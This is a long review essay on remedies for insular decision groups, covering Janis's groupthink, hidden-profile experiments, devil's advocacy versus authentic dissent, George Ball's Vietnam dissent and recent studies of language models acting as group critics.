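# Devil's advocates, premortems, dissent channels and outside review as remedies for insular decision groups

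## How closed groups go wrong, and what each remedy is meant to change

Small groups that share a background, a mission and a stake in their own plan tend to stop hearing objections to it. Organisations have tried four main remedies. A devil's advocate is appointed to object regardless of their own view. In a premortem, the team assumes that the plan has already failed and writes down why. A dissent channel gives staff a protected way to take disagreement past their own managers. Outside review brings in people who do not answer to the decision-makers. Governments and engineering organisations have used some of these remedies for decades. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, have reason to consider them too, because a few people there decide when a model is safe enough to release.

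Which remedy helps depends on what has gone wrong in the group. For fifty years most answers to that have started from groupthink.

### Groupthink and its critics

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, introduced his theory of groupthink in a 1971 magazine article and expanded it into a book the next year. He defined groupthink as a cohesive group's tendency to put agreement ahead of examining alternatives. He compared four American foreign policy fiascos (Pearl Harbor, the escalation in Korea, the Bay of Pigs landing and the escalation in Vietnam) with two decisions he thought the government had made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added Watergate to his cases.

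Janis's theory is a causal chain that starts with cohesion, which he thought necessary but not sufficient. The next link is a set of faults in how the group works: it is insulated, its leader pushes a preferred option, it has no methodical procedure, and its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress adds to these, especially when an outside threat is combined with little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. Under these conditions Janis expected eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They censor themselves, pressure anyone who dissents and take silence for unanimity, while self-appointed "mindguards" keep unwelcome information out. The group then considers few options, neglects the risks of the one it prefers and makes no contingency plan.

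Janis also gave leaders a list of precautions. They should ask every member to evaluate ideas critically, withhold their own view when they set the task, and skip some meetings. Several independent groups should work on the same problem, and the main group should examine all workable alternatives. Members should discuss the matter with trusted outsiders, outside experts should challenge the group at its meetings, and a different member should play devil's advocate each time. His list does not include premortems or dissent channels.

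*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the case studies and 11 laboratory studies of groupthink and found little support in either for the role of cohesion, which is central to the theory. The most rigorous case analysis, by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992, coded ten historical decisions from accounts in published books and articles. It agreed with Janis about which of his seven cases were groupthink, though the accounts were written after the outcomes were known, which may have contributed to the agreement with Janis. It also found that agreement-seeking was strongly linked to structural and procedural faults but only weakly linked to cohesion and stressful circumstances. Several laboratory studies found that cohesion had no effect or the opposite of the predicted effect, with members of cohesive groups censoring themselves less.

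The evidence is stronger for Janis's claim about leadership. In one experiment, groups with directive leaders used less of the available information and suggested fewer solutions, and three other experiments gave broadly similar results. Some evidence also supports his claim about decision procedures.

Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, judges the model much more harshly than Esser, who thought it too early to pass judgement. Aldag cites Won-Woo Park's 2000 test of 23 relationships that the model predicts, in which two were significant in the predicted direction and seven were significant in the opposite direction. He also complains that people now apply the word "groupthink" to any process that precedes a bad outcome, which makes the link between groupthink and bad outcomes true by definition. Janis himself called a case groupthink only if it showed practically all the symptoms, along with the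 conditions and the consequences.

One defence of Janis is that he was writing about frightening, high-stakes decisions, which students ranking survival gear do not face. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues came closer to his conditions in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*. They gave some groups shared labels to build cohesion, and told some that a videotape of a poor performance would be used in training classes. Cohesive groups under this threat did make poor decisions. But if the theory covers only such situations, it can't be applied to an ordinary product meeting. Janis was probably mostly wrong that friendliness harms decisions and mostly right that leaders harm them by announcing their preference early, so his full model is a poor basis for choosing a remedy.

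### Three failures with better evidence

Researchers have tested some narrower failures more thoroughly, beginning with conformity. Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s set one person against a unanimous majority and showed that people will go along with a group even against obvious facts. Conformity can also occur without anyone intending it, when each doubter assumes that nobody else has doubts and keeps quiet. Clark McCauley reanalyzed Janis's cases and concluded, according to Esser, that some advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions complied in public without being persuaded, while members in the other groupthink cases had come to believe the group's view. A protected route for dissent can help people who privately disagree, but not those who no longer have an objection.

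Groups also talk too much about what everyone already knows. The standard test for this is the hidden profile, a decision task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

| | Merits of A known | Merits of B known | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2 | A leads 3 to 2 |
| Member 2 | a1, a2, a3 | b3, b4 | A leads 3 to 2 |
| Member 3 | a1, a2, a3 | b5, b6 | A leads 3 to 2 |
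| All three together | a1, a2, a3 | b1 to b6 | B leads 6 to 3 |

All three arrive preferring A, and a vote at the start would be unanimous and wrong. Discussion will probably not correct the error. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. All three know a1, so it comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, while b1, which only one member knows, comes up 30% of the time. On average the group hears 2.0 merits of A and 1.8 of B, so A still sounds slightly better. A member who kept an honest tally would need to hear only two of the four merits of B that she lacked to put B ahead, 4 to 3. At these rates that happens about 35% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because people who prefer A are more likely to bring up A's merits.

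Stasser and Titus (1985) proposed and tested this mechanism in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Students in groups of four chose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although each group collectively had all the information and the experimenters had warned members that others might know different things. Where the materials favoured one particular rival, the share of members who preferred him rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. The seven groups that chose A with divided information had all started with at least two members who already liked him, so their choice may owe more to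 initial support than to pooled facts.

The result has held up. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that paying people and giving them a common goal does not remove the problem. Beliefs about the task do seem to matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), 67% of groups that thought they had enough evidence to solve a crime named the right suspect, compared with 35% of groups that thought the evidence was insufficient. This is discouraging for strategy and safety decisions, where people rarely think the evidence is conclusive.

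Part of the explanation is social. The National Communication Association notes that colleagues can confirm a shared fact but must take an unshared one on trust, and that members seem more competent when they mention shared facts.

Even when a group shares every fact, its members still seek and favour information that fits the preference they came in with. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail a hidden profile for this reason alone, with all the facts shared. They also describe experiments on what happens when people learn one another's preferences. Participants solved the problem 61% of the time when they did not know what their supposed colleagues favoured, and 28% of the time when they did. In face-to-face groups with no critic present, 40% succeeded when they exchanged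 facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they began with preferences.

### Sorting the remedies

The remedies differ in whether the critic is assigned to object or does so out of conviction, and in whether the critic belongs to the group. The table also includes dialectical inquiry, in which a second group builds a full counter-plan from opposite assumptions and the two groups debate.

| Remedy | Assigned or convinced | Inside or outside | Failure it mainly addresses |
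|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Assigned | Inside | Conformity |
| Dialectical inquiry | Assigned | Usually inside | Search for confirming evidence |
| Premortem | Assigned, to everyone at once | Inside | Conformity; search for confirming evidence |
| Dissent channel | Convinced | Inside the organisation, outside the deciding circle | Conformity under managers; facts that only staff hold |
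| Red team attacking a plan | Assigned | Either | Search for confirming evidence |
| Outside review | Convinced, if free to reach any verdict | Outside | Search for confirming evidence; facts the group lacks |

The worked example shows why the remedy should match the problem. If Member 1 is the devil's advocate against A, she can break the unanimity, but she knows only b1 and b2. The other four merits of B stay unshared unless her colleagues respond with what they know. In a premortem, all three members give reasons why A might fail, so those four facts are more likely to come out, but only to the extent that a merit of B seems like a reason for A to fail. A dissent channel helps when the person who holds the missing fact is not in the meeting.

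Pooling information cannot help if nobody in the organisation has the relevant fact. Stasser and Titus acknowledge in a footnote that their "best" option is best only relative to what the group collectively knows, and that fuller information might favour another. Outsiders can supply the missing facts, and they have less to lose by stating them. They can also arrive with a fixed view of their own, as critics accused Team B, the 1976 outside review of CIA estimates, of doing.

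### What "red team" means

The term "red team" covers several activities. Sunstein and Hastie (2015) explain in *How to defeat groupthink* that in military training, a red team plays the enemy and tries to defeat the main team in a simulated mission. In another version, the team builds the strongest case it can against a proposal. NASA's reviews of mission plans include both kinds, sometimes called "murder boards". Some law firms pay attorneys from a separate firm to develop and present the case against their client.

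AI companies mostly use "red-teaming" in a narrower sense, to mean attacking an AI model to find its faults. This can show that a model will help with a dangerous request. But a company can do a lot of it without anyone questioning whether to release the model anyway, whether the threshold for release is sensible, or whether the schedule left enough time for proper testing.

Sunstein and Hastie think red teams are much better than devil's advocates, who are less effective because they argue for views they don't hold. But they are more confident than the evidence warrants. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, sees some value in mock trials and war games but finds little general evidence that red teams improve group decisions.

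### What the experiments measure

Claims that a remedy "works" use quite different measures of success. The clearest is whether the group reaches the correct answer, which is built into hidden-profile tasks and becomes known for forecasts once the result is in. Collins describes a sales-forecasting experiment in which discussion aimed at consensus cut the error of the members' average estimate by 0.8%, while letting the group choose one member to decide cut it by 7.5%. The chosen members would have done better still if they had not moved towards the group's average after the discussion. Real strategic decisions can seldom be scored this way, because nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected option.

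Researchers often fall back on judges' ratings of the quality of the group's solution, but judges disagree. In one groupthink experiment in Esser's review, agreement between raters ran from .50 to .76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Another study relied on a single rating, so nobody could check it. For historical cases, researchers use the outcome instead. A study of 19 international crises, co-written by Janis, found worse outcomes for American interests where the decision process had more defects. That supports caring about process, although easier crises may have allowed both calmer deliberation and better results.

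Many experiments instead count how many facts members seek or mention. This is a reasonable proxy when those are the facts the group was missing. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that decision quality depended only on how much unshared information a group discussed, so more discussion of shared facts did not improve decisions. Even discussing unshared facts may not be enough. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which assigned advocates brought out more unshared facts but the decisions were no better, as one would expect if members heard the new facts and discounted them.

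Confidence and satisfaction are even weaker evidence, and can be misleading. In one experiment that Esser reviews, the most cohesive groups were the most confident, but groups of medium cohesion made the best decisions. Discomfort is an equally poor guide. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better choices than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The devil's advocate would have seemed to fail if the researchers had asked only how members felt about the meeting.

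## Devil's advocates: the procedure and the experiments

The devil's advocate began as an office of the Catholic Church. From 1587 an official called the Promoter of the Faith argued against each candidate for sainthood and looked for weaknesses in the evidence of virtue and miracles. In 1983 Pope John Paul II removed most of this adversarial role. He canonised 482 people, several times as many as all the earlier popes of the twentieth century together, and most of them after the change.

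This rise doesn't by itself show that the office worked, though people often cite it as proof. The same reform reduced the number of miracles a candidate needed, and John Paul II wanted saints from more parts of the world. Three groups of martyrs, from Korea, Vietnam and China, make up 340 of the 482. Nearly all of them had been beatified (the step before sainthood) by earlier popes, while the office still had its full powers. The count also doesn't show whether the Church now makes more mistakes, since the Promoter may have stopped bad candidates or only slowed down good ones.

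Management researchers have an easier time of it, because they can give the same problem to groups with and without a critic.

### The procedure and its rivals

In business planning the role became a written procedure. The group usually splits in two:

1. The first half writes a recommendation, with the assumptions and facts behind it.
2. The second half writes a critique. It tries to find everything wrong with the recommendation, above all with the assumptions, and offers no plan of its own.
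3. The first half revises the recommendation to answer the critique.
4. The two halves repeat the exchange until both can accept the result.

One appointed critic can take the place of the second half of the group. Some organisations make the role permanent, as Israeli military intelligence did after the 1973 war.

Suppose a firm's planners want to build a second factory because they expect sales to grow by 10% a year. A devil's advocate might point out that the 10% comes from two unusually good years, and ask whether the factory would still pay for itself at 3%. The planners would then have to defend their forecast or change the plan.

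In dialectical inquiry, the other half of the group might instead assume that sales will stall and a competitor will cut its prices, then work out the best plan under those assumptions, such as leasing spare capacity for two years. The two halves would debate until they agreed on which assumptions to accept, then write a joint plan based on them. Researchers compare both methods with the expert approach, in which staff specialists give managers the factory proposal and the analysis behind it, and nobody is assigned to attack it.

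Richard Mason, who proposed dialectical inquiry for business planning in 1969, thought that a devil's advocate could defeat a plan without helping anyone find a better one. Dialectical inquiry fixes this, but the group has to write two full plans. It can also mislead people into thinking that one of the two plans must be right. For example, a plan that assumes a boom in sales and a plan that assumes a stall are both wrong if sales grow at 3%.

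### Tests against consensus and expert advice

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published the best-known comparison in 1986. They gave groups of business students a company case and had them use devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or a discussion aimed at consensus. Judges then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but not better recommendations.

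Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to go on working together and more ready to accept the decision. Acceptance matters when the same people have to carry out the plan. A student who dislikes the group's decision can forget about it after the session, but a manager may spend the next year stalling. The experiment could measure only the benefit of the better plan, not how much resentment might later reduce that benefit.

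Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked at where the improvement came from. Groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their own members' average. Consensus groups did not, so by this standard their members gained nothing measurable from discussion. Beating the average is a fairly weak test, though, because a firm that can identify its best planner would want to know whether the group beats that person.

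Reliance on students is an obvious weakness in this research. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, instead recruited fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again beat consensus, which makes it less likely that the first result came from inexperience. However, these were still laboratory groups, and nobody's budget or promotion depended on the plan.

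Another set of experiments used expert advice as the baseline, and some of them had no live critic. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people read a company case, received an expert's analysis, a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical treatment in writing or on videotape, and then produced strategies for the company. This design isolates the effect of reading or hearing an objection, but it doesn't test what happens when someone has to criticise a superior in person or when a group has to decide how to treat the critic.

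Charles Schwenk pooled this literature in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. They also cite evidence that teams decide better when their members disagree beforehand. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, claim more broadly that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improve group performance over expert approaches without conflict. The evidence for individuals doesn't establish the claim for groups, because a group must discuss a critique as well as think about it, and may drop the subject to avoid conflict.

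Researchers disagreed for years about which of the two methods was better, and Schwenk (1989) tried to resolve the dispute in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*. For most organisations, using either method probably matters more than which one they choose. Devil's advocacy takes less effort, and in the 1986 experiment it led to recommendations about as good. Dialectical inquiry seems worth the extra effort when people suspect that the basic assumptions are wrong, because it did better on assumptions in that experiment.

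It is also hard to say how much of the benefit comes from opposition. A group that follows either procedure has to write out its reasoning, hear a challenge to it and review the plan. A second look without a critic might catch some of the same mistakes. Experiments that compare a critic with free discussion can't separate the effect of opposition from the effects of the other steps, so they support the whole procedure more firmly than the critic's role in it.

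### A test with a right answer

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon avoided the need for judges by using a murder mystery with a known culprit, which Stasser had used to study hidden profiles. They asked one member of each experimental group to question assumptions, probe the others' thinking and encourage them to think differently (Roberto, 2012). These groups did much better than groups that had only the original instructions.

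The critic's instructions help explain why this could work, since a colleague who has to say why he ruled somebody out may mention a clue that nobody else has seen. Organisations that borrow the technique should probably copy these instructions and tell the advocate to ask questions as well as make objections.

*Uncovering hidden profiles*, the published report of the experiment, warns that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger, meaning that the facts everyone shares point more firmly to the wrong answer. It also recommends the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking and constructive conflict. This advice is sensible because the groups with an advocate also had more personal conflict, but teams with such norms are the least likely to need an advocate. A closed group with a shared mission may treat the advocate as disloyal, or listen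 politely and ignore her objections.

### George Ball and the Vietnam War

According to a well-known accusation, the second of these happened to George Ball, under secretary of state to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In November 1961 Ball warned Kennedy against proposals to send troops to Vietnam, saying that 300,000 American soldiers would be there within five years. Kennedy told him that he was "crazier than Hell", as American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) recounts, and Ball didn't press the argument again while Kennedy was president. At the end of 1966 the United States had about 385,000 troops in Vietnam.

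Ball took up the case again under Johnson. In October 1964 he wrote a long memorandum that went through the assumptions behind the policy one at a time, much as the second half of a devil's advocate group is supposed to do. Nobody had assigned him to write it. Johnson called him the devil's advocate, but Ball explained in his memoirs that the president wanted a harmless explanation ready in case outsiders heard that a senior official opposed the war. Ball was annoyed when later writers took the label literally and treated his years of authentic dissent as role-play.

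In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson (1968), who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House, argued that this label was part of the problem. He described what he called the domestication of dissenters. Once Ball began to express doubts, Thomson wrote, his colleagues "warmly institutionalized" him as the in-house critic and invited him to speak from time to time. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, his colleagues could feel that they had given the other side a hearing, and the escalation continued. Thomson said the same thing had happened to him on a smaller scale, when a superior took to calling him his favourite dove.

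The record of July 1965 supports much of this accusation. On 21 July Johnson gave Ball time at a White House meeting to argue for getting out. Ball said that the United States could not win, and that a great power's failure to defeat guerrillas would do more damage than a withdrawal. A week later Johnson announced that he was raising troop numbers from 75,000 to 125,000.

Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and others at the meeting did answer Ball. They argued that abandoning a commitment would destroy American credibility and encourage the communist powers, which was a serious reply to his claim that withdrawal would do the United States less harm than staying. But they said much less about his other claim, that more troops would not bring victory, and the decision depended on it. If the war could not be won, the United States would lose its credibility anyway, later and after greater losses.

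In the written procedure, the planners have to revise their recommendation after the critique and return it to the critic. Ball could make his case as often as he liked, but he couldn't make his colleagues answer each objection before the next escalation. So to a large extent they did listen to him instead of answering him. Thomson's explanation of the motives is more speculative, since he was guessing how Ball and the others felt. Johnson may simply have weighed the argument and rejected it because he feared the political consequences of losing a war.

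Ball stayed in the government until the autumn of 1966, and people still argue about whether he should have. The American Conservative's *Where Is Joe Biden's 'Devil's Advocate'?* reports that his critics accuse him of putting access to power above his convictions and say he could have given the antiwar movement invaluable credibility. Bill Moyers, one of Johnson's aides, replies that a resignation would have made headlines for a day or two and ended Ball's influence inside the government. Moyers isn't a neutral witness, since Thomson named him as another of the domesticated doubters. But the article also reports that Senator William Fulbright was alarmed when Ball left, because Johnson would now hear fewer contrary views. Thomson himself allowed that things might have got worse faster without Ball.

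Ball's case shows that a critic can be senior, well informed, sincere and correct, and still change very little if the people in charge only have to listen to him. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens. People also remember Ball because he was right, and they have mostly forgotten the officials who objected to policies that turned out well.

### Language models in the role

Researchers have begun to use large language models as devil's advocates, because a model doesn't risk a career or social discomfort by dissenting. The early results were modest. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also saw a prediction from a separate computer program, which the researchers had trained on biased data. GPT-3.5,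 an older OpenAI model, then challenged either the program's prediction or the group's majority view. In some groups it posted three criticisms at the start, and in others it took part throughout the discussion.

Of the four versions, only the one that argued with the program's prediction throughout made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), which is weak evidence given that four versions were tested. It came mainly on ordinary cases, not on the kind of defendant the program had been trained to get wrong. When the model challenged the majority, as a devil's advocate normally does, it had no significant effect. Members of the most accurate groups gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork, so results and feelings diverged much as in the 1986 experiment.

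A newer experiment found a much bigger improvement. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden profile in which they had to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 followed the chat in two-thirds of the groups. It was not told which candidate was best, but it could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. All three members voted for the best candidate in 32.6% of the unaided groups and 56.5% of the groups with GPT-5, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

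This is good evidence for the package but provides little evidence about devil's advocacy, because the experiment never tested the three kinds of message separately. The summaries alone might have produced most of the effect. The task also didn't test a group that agrees too early, since each member's facts pointed to a different candidate and the three members therefore began with reasons to disagree.

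Some of the improvement probably came from helping people to reach agreement. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously for somebody. With the private version, the odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times as high. If half of the unaided groups were unanimous, about 80% of the groups with private messages would have been. Of the unanimous groups, 65% would then have been right without the model and 70% with it, a far smaller difference than in the headline figures. How much of the improvement came from agreement depends on how many unaided groups were unanimous. Help in reaching agreement is useful for three strangers in a chat room, but a leadership team that already agrees too easily needs something else.

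In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a team's situation. They put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", gave the seniors a say over the junior's bonus, and wrote the instructions so that the junior would prefer a riskier option. Every group made one decision unaided and one with GPT-4o. In half of the groups, the model posted its own counterarguments every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

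With the plain counterarguments, the juniors' average rating of the decision process rose from 3.79 to 4.92 on a seven-point scale. But across the experiment, the decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. One junior remarked that if the outcome was going to be the same, the group might as well decide without the AI. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, a 2025 paper on a similar system, also reports that the model made one junior feel less alone, while another doubted that it was worth the effort. This looks a lot like Thomson's description of Ball, in which the dissenter felt better but the decision didn't change. The task had no right answer, though, so following the seniors' preference wasn't necessarily a mistake.

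The private relay was supposed to protect the juniors, but their sense of psychological safety fell to 3.17, from 4.25 without the AI, and they felt more marginalised. The seniors didn't know that a colleague might be behind the AI's messages, and some said they had ignored them because they came from an AI. A junior who used the relay could therefore watch the others dismiss her argument and have no way to defend it. Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the exact numbers may not replicate. The mechanism is still plausible, because people can easily dismiss an objection when nobody appears to stand behind it.

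Hiding the fact that a team member is an AI doesn't solve this. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 905 people in which some teams of three included one or two undisclosed AI members. People were poor at spotting them. Contrarian AI members lowered psychological safety and, as outside raters judged it, the quality of the discussion, while supportive ones improved the discussion. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) also found that contrarian AI members made people less satisfied with their team. Unlike with a proper devil's advocate, teammates didn't know that these AI members had been assigned to disagree, so they saw only colleagues who kept finding fault. Announcing the role may make the criticism tolerable, even if it also makes the criticism easier to discount.

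The critic may not need to be in the conversation. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice Interaction Designers*, asked 45 design students, each working alone, to redesign a city's website for reporting potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, some students reviewed their work unaided, some followed written steps for thinking through objections from residents and officials, and some received those objections from a deliberately adversarial AI. The written steps and the AI both led students to reconsider more and make more improvements than unaided review did. Compared with the written steps, the AI raised more conflicting points of view and led students to produce and discard more ideas. But much of the benefit came from a page of instructions, which a planning team could try before appointing a critic of any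 kind.

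## Assigned critics compared with people who really disagree

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, has spent years studying authentic dissent, in which the person who disagrees actually holds the view. She argues that an assigned critic can't reproduce its effects, and she doubts that any instructions can turn a colleague into a useful critic. Popular writers have concluded from her findings that nobody should appoint a devil's advocate, which goes well beyond what her experiments show.

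### Nemeth's argument

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*, Nemeth argues that dissent helps a group even when the dissenter is wrong, because listeners start to search for more information, consider more options and think about both sides. She thinks most people overlook this benefit and listen to a dissenter because the dissenter might be right. In *Dissent as Driving Cognition, Attitudes, and Judgments*, she credits the effect to minorities in particular and argues that a person's thinking tends to narrow when a majority disagrees with them.

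Her next premise is that dissenters who believe their position and have the courage to keep stating it make other people face the possibility that they are mistaken. Colleagues have little reason to reconsider when they hear a devil's advocate, because they know the advocate is playing a part, even if the advocate happens to agree with the argument. They also can't persuade the advocate to change position, because the position was assigned.

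Group members can answer a devil's advocate's objections, and in doing so they may think of new arguments for the original plan. Nemeth concludes that people who face a devil's advocate "seem to be convincing themselves that they were right all along". The group then keeps its first decision and may also believe the decision has survived a test.

This argument is about what motivates people to think, and it applies less well when a group lacks facts. If the planners of a new factory don't know that the site floods, an assigned critic who finds the flood records helps them whether or not she cares about the factory. Conviction should matter most when the group already has the facts and isn't thinking about them.

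### The two experiments of 2001

Nemeth and her students published two experiments in 2001. In one, each participant sat at a table with three other people, behind partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier testing that people would favor low awards, and every participant started below $150,000.

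The messages on the screen came from a program and not from the other people at the table. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two colleagues agreed with her. What she learned about the remaining colleague, person B, depended on the condition:

- With no dissent, B agreed as well.
- With authentic dissent, B argued for high compensation as his own opinion.
- With a devil's advocate, B made exactly the same arguments, but the participant knew that the experimenter had asked him to.

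Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and recorded which side each thought favoured. People who faced authentic dissent had the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in support of their own position than those who faced authentic dissent. Authentic dissent also did better at changing people's attitudes directly, according to the journal abstract reprinted in *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*

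One possible objection is that participants didn't know what B really thought when he played devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) addressed this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by varying what participants knew. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, while an accomplice typed objections from a script. Some participants believed she was giving her own opinion. Others knew she was playing devil's advocate. Of these, some didn't know her real view, some knew she disagreed with her lines, and some knew she agreed with them. Afterwards, everyone wrote down as many solutions as they could.

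Participants produced more and better solutions after authentic dissent than after any of the three versions of devil's advocacy, which did not differ from one another. Most surprisingly, authentic dissent worked better even than an advocate whom everyone knew to be sincere. She held the same belief as the authentic dissenter and typed the same words, and the only difference was that somebody had asked her to do it. If this result holds outside the laboratory, Lyndon Johnson may have weakened George Ball's case against the Vietnam War simply by calling him the devil's advocate.

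Neither experiment contained a sincere dissenter. A program or an accomplice delivered the objections in every condition, and the researchers varied whether people believed the critic was sincere. This design isolates sincerity well, but it leaves out much of what makes real critics useful. Real dissenters can answer questions, and they have often studied the problem because it worries them. The design also omits the revision after the critique, which is the best part of the written devil's advocate procedure.

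A bigger limitation is that the experiments didn't measure whether anyone decided correctly. There is no correct award for pain and suffering, so a participant who moved towards a higher one hadn't necessarily improved her judgement. The management problem did produce ratings of quality, but a group can still choose badly from a long list of good solutions. Nemeth's account also gives no sample sizes. This matters most for the finding that the three kinds of devil's advocate did equally badly, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

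### Groups that disagree before they meet

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, the German researchers Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) used disagreement that already existed. They asked 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations which option they preferred, then formed groups of three in which either everyone favoured the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

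The researchers measured whether a group looked mainly for information that supported the option it already preferred, as a team that wants to buy a company might ask for another report on its growth but none on its debts. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than devil's advocacy did, although a more balanced search is only a step towards a better decision. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, which fits Nemeth's view that a real opponent makes people less sure of themselves. This is better evidence for organisations than the 2001 experiments, because the participants worked in organisations and the dissenters believed what they were saying.

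Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, gave groups of three students a task with a right answer: choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad, while each rival had four good and six bad. The researchers divided the facts so that each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, but four good and only two bad for every rival. Most students therefore began with the wrong favourite. The researchers asked each student privately for a favourite, then used the answers to form groups that agreed or disagreed. They analysed 135 groups, including 19 whose members all had the full information.

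| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three members prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all of them are wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one prefers the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member has all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, as Nemeth would predict, but the evidence is not very strong (p = 0.044), and about three-quarters of those groups still chose the wrong pilot. Having one member who was right helped much more, even though that member had no better information than the others and couldn't prove the case alone.

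Videotapes of the discussions show how disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed from the start. In one group that agreed, members named their favourite and stopped without exchanging any facts. When members favoured different wrong candidates, the longer argument brought out facts about the best candidate even though nobody was promoting him.

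Three-person groups with a single dissenter succeeded about as often (44%) as groups in which all three members disagreed (43%). This may not carry over to larger groups, because one dissenter among twelve people faces much more pressure to give in than one among three.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In their original hidden-profile study, Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement in some groups, and only 12% of those groups found the right answer, compared with 24% of the groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute this to the method, since members' actual preferences matched the intended pattern in at most 15 of 57 groups. They also describe a 2002 experiment in which only 5% of groups with a lone dissenter found the right answer. Half of the groups with three-way disagreement found it, but the task had only three options, so one member of each such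 group always favoured the correct one.

In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) adapted the pilot task for 30 groups of people who already knew one another. Half the groups disagreed beforehand. Klocke also trained two-thirds of the groups to avoid common mistakes. In one exercise, each person completed a jigsaw puzzle of a house in their own colour, and then the group found that its joint puzzle worked only in a colour nobody had used.

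Disagreement had no significant overall effect on the decisions, and neither did the training, although trained groups discussed more facts. Among the ten untrained groups, those that disagreed did somewhat better, but the difference was significant only by a lenient test (one-tailed p < 0.10). With so few groups, Klocke could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in 2006, so the experiment is weak evidence either way. Members who disagreed were more inclined to mention facts that favoured their own candidate, perhaps because the materials gave them stronger preferences than in 2006. People with firm views may argue mainly for their own side, and the group then depends on having someone to argue for each serious option.

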